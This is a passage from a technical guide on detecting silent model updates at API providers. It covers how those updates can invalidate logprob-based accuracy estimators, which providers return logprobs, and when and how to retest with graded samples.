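Chauvin and colleagues also sent hourly requests to 189 live endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months in 2025. An ordinary significance test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every hour, would produce about 438 false alarms per endpoint in a year. So they instead compared each set of 24 responses with the previous 24, and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

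There were 37 suspected changes at seven providers, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 per endpoint per year, and OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. Thirty-four of the changes affected open-weight models, so choosing a model with public weights doesn't guarantee that a hosted copy will stay the same.

No provider confirmed any of the changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Some of the 37 changes may have been harmless. In one case, on the provider Chutes, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text.

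Comparing each day's responses with the previous day's works for finding sudden changes, but it could miss a model that drifts a little every day. An operator who relies on an accuracy estimator should also keep the responses from the day of the test and compare new ones with them.

### What changed in Claude Code in spring 2026

Providers sometimes explain a change afterwards. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about its coding tool to three changes:

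- On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten waiting times. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug made the tool do this on every later turn, so the model lost track of why it had made earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep responses short. It removed the instruction on April 20 after one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

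The changes affected different users at different times, which made them hard to tell apart from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first, and Anthropic says users' reports allowed it to find and fix them. The instruction about length had passed several weeks of internal testing, and the drop appeared only when Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations.

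None of this reached Anthropic's API, so an operator calling the model directly would have seen no change, but faults in the previous year did affect the API. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), one bug degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's responses from August 5 to September 4, with more impact in the last week, and a second affected some responses from Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. Anthropic again credited user reports with helping to isolate the bugs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that running the service on three hardware platforms makes such faults harder to manage.

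Neither account mentions accuracy estimators, so there is no evidence that these incidents broke one. The accounts do show how long a fault can go unidentified. Weekly checks of 81 graded answers per slice would not have revealed a 3% drop either, because their margin of error is about 10 points.

### Which providers return logprobs

An estimator built on logprobs also stops working if the provider no longer returns them. For OpenAI's newest models, *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for logprobs unless reasoning effort is set to "none", a setting that some of the models do not have.

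| Model or provider | Logprobs per token | As of |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | Late 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | None with reasoning; up to 20 without it, if the general API limit applies | Late 2026 |
| Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible API | None | Late 2026 |
| xAI | 8 | 2025 |
| Azure, Fireworks | 5 | 2025 |
| Other providers that returned logprobs on OpenRouter | 20 | 2025 |

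Chauvin and colleagues obtained the 2025 figures by sending requests, and providers may have changed their limits since. Google's Gemini also returned logprobs in 2025. OpenAI's *Changelog* entry for the November 17, 2026 release of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol does not mention logprobs, so an operator would have to send a request to find out whether these models return them.

If a provider doesn't return token log-probabilities (logprobs), nobody can test or use an estimator based on them, and the operator has to rely on the model's text, a second model or grading. Several of the strongest closed models now don't return logprobs. Turning reasoning off to get them doesn't solve the problem if users receive answers written with reasoning on, because those answers have a different accuracy.

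Even a model that supports logprobs may not return them for every request. In *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user found them missing specifically for longer prompts. Someone who appears to be OpenAI staff replied that the field is optional by design. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user who wanted logprobs as a confidence signal for classification got an empty list whenever the model had to follow a fixed output format. If long prompts are harder and their responses lack logprobs, an average over the remaining responses will overstate accuracy. The operator should therefore track the share of responses without logprobs.

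The number of alternatives also matters, because truncation lowers the computed entropy. If an operator moves the same model from a provider that returns 20 alternatives to a provider that returns five, entropy could fall even though the answers haven't changed.

### Why a detected change does not settle the matter

Logprob tracking shows that a model's probabilities have changed, but not whether the estimator still works. In the earlier example, the 60% estimate for Model A was exact when half of its answers had low entropy (90% right) and half had high entropy (30% right). If 70% of the answers have low entropy after an update, the estimate rises to 72%, whether or not the model's accuracy has changed.

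If the update improved the model and 72% of its answers are now right, the estimator still works. If the update made the model more confident without changing its answers, accuracy is still 60% and the estimate is 12 points too high. The logprobs could change by the same amount in both cases and set off the same alarm, so the only way to tell the cases apart is to grade answers from the updated model.

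A test that detects one step of fine-tuning will also raise alarms for changes too small to affect accuracy. But an estimator can also fail without an alarm. Users may start asking different questions, or the operator may edit a prompt that the one-letter request doesn't include. Chauvin and colleagues point out that a provider could shorten responses by making the end-of-text token more likely, which would leave the first token's logprobs unchanged. Shorter responses would lower any statistic summed over the response, such as total entropy. A provider could also recognize the monitoring request and treat it differently, though Chauvin and colleagues think this would damage its reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

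### When to retest

Some events call for a retest whether or not a monitor has raised an alarm:

| Event | Example or reason |
|---|---|
| The operator switches models | OpenAI set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4.1 nano |
| A model name points to a new version | OpenAI updated the model behind "chat-latest" at least four times from June to November 2026 |
| The provider fixes a fault | OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug in GPT-6 Sol and Luna on September 25, 2026 and advised rerunning evaluations |
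| The operator changes the prompt, temperature, reasoning effort or number format | Each can change the signal, the accuracy or both |
| The operator moves the same model to another provider | The hardware, number format and number of logprobs may differ |
| Logprob tracking or a text comparison raises an alarm | The cause is unknown until someone investigates |
| More responses arrive without logprobs, or with fewer alternatives | The estimate may cover a different set of answers |
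| Requests change in kind, or routine grades disagree with the estimate | The link between score and accuracy may have moved |

Improvements such as the image fix can also undo the test. An estimator fitted while the bug was present learned from answers that were wrong more often than the model's answers are now. Using a dated model name, where the provider offers one, avoids the second event but not the others.

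The operator needs to run the full validation procedure on a new model. After a smaller change, the operator can start without grading any answers, by resending a saved set of requests, confirming that the same number of logprobs comes back, and comparing the new distribution of scores with the old one. If the scores have moved outside the range used for fitting, the operator should stop using the estimate until someone has graded new answers.

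If the scores look normal, the smallest useful retest for short answers is to rerun the saved test questions and grade only the answers that have changed, since the old grades still apply to the rest. If a fifth of 323 answers are different, the operator grades 65 answers instead of 323. The operator then compares the new estimate with the new accuracy, using the same 5-point margin as in the original test.

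Reusing the questions also gives a more precise estimate of the change in accuracy. Suppose that, out of 323 answers, 25 went from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by 3.1 points, with a margin of error of about 3.8 points. With two separate samples of 323 questions, the margin would be about 7 points.

Nearly every long answer will have new wording, so someone has to grade a fresh random sample. Grading about 81 answers drawn from all the traffic would show whether the overall estimate is off by more than roughly 10 points, and would cost about $7 at the TikTok study's human rate. To find an error confined to one slice, the operator needs about that many answers from each slice. With only 20 per slice, the margin of error is about 20 points, so the sample would reveal little besides a very large drop in accuracy.
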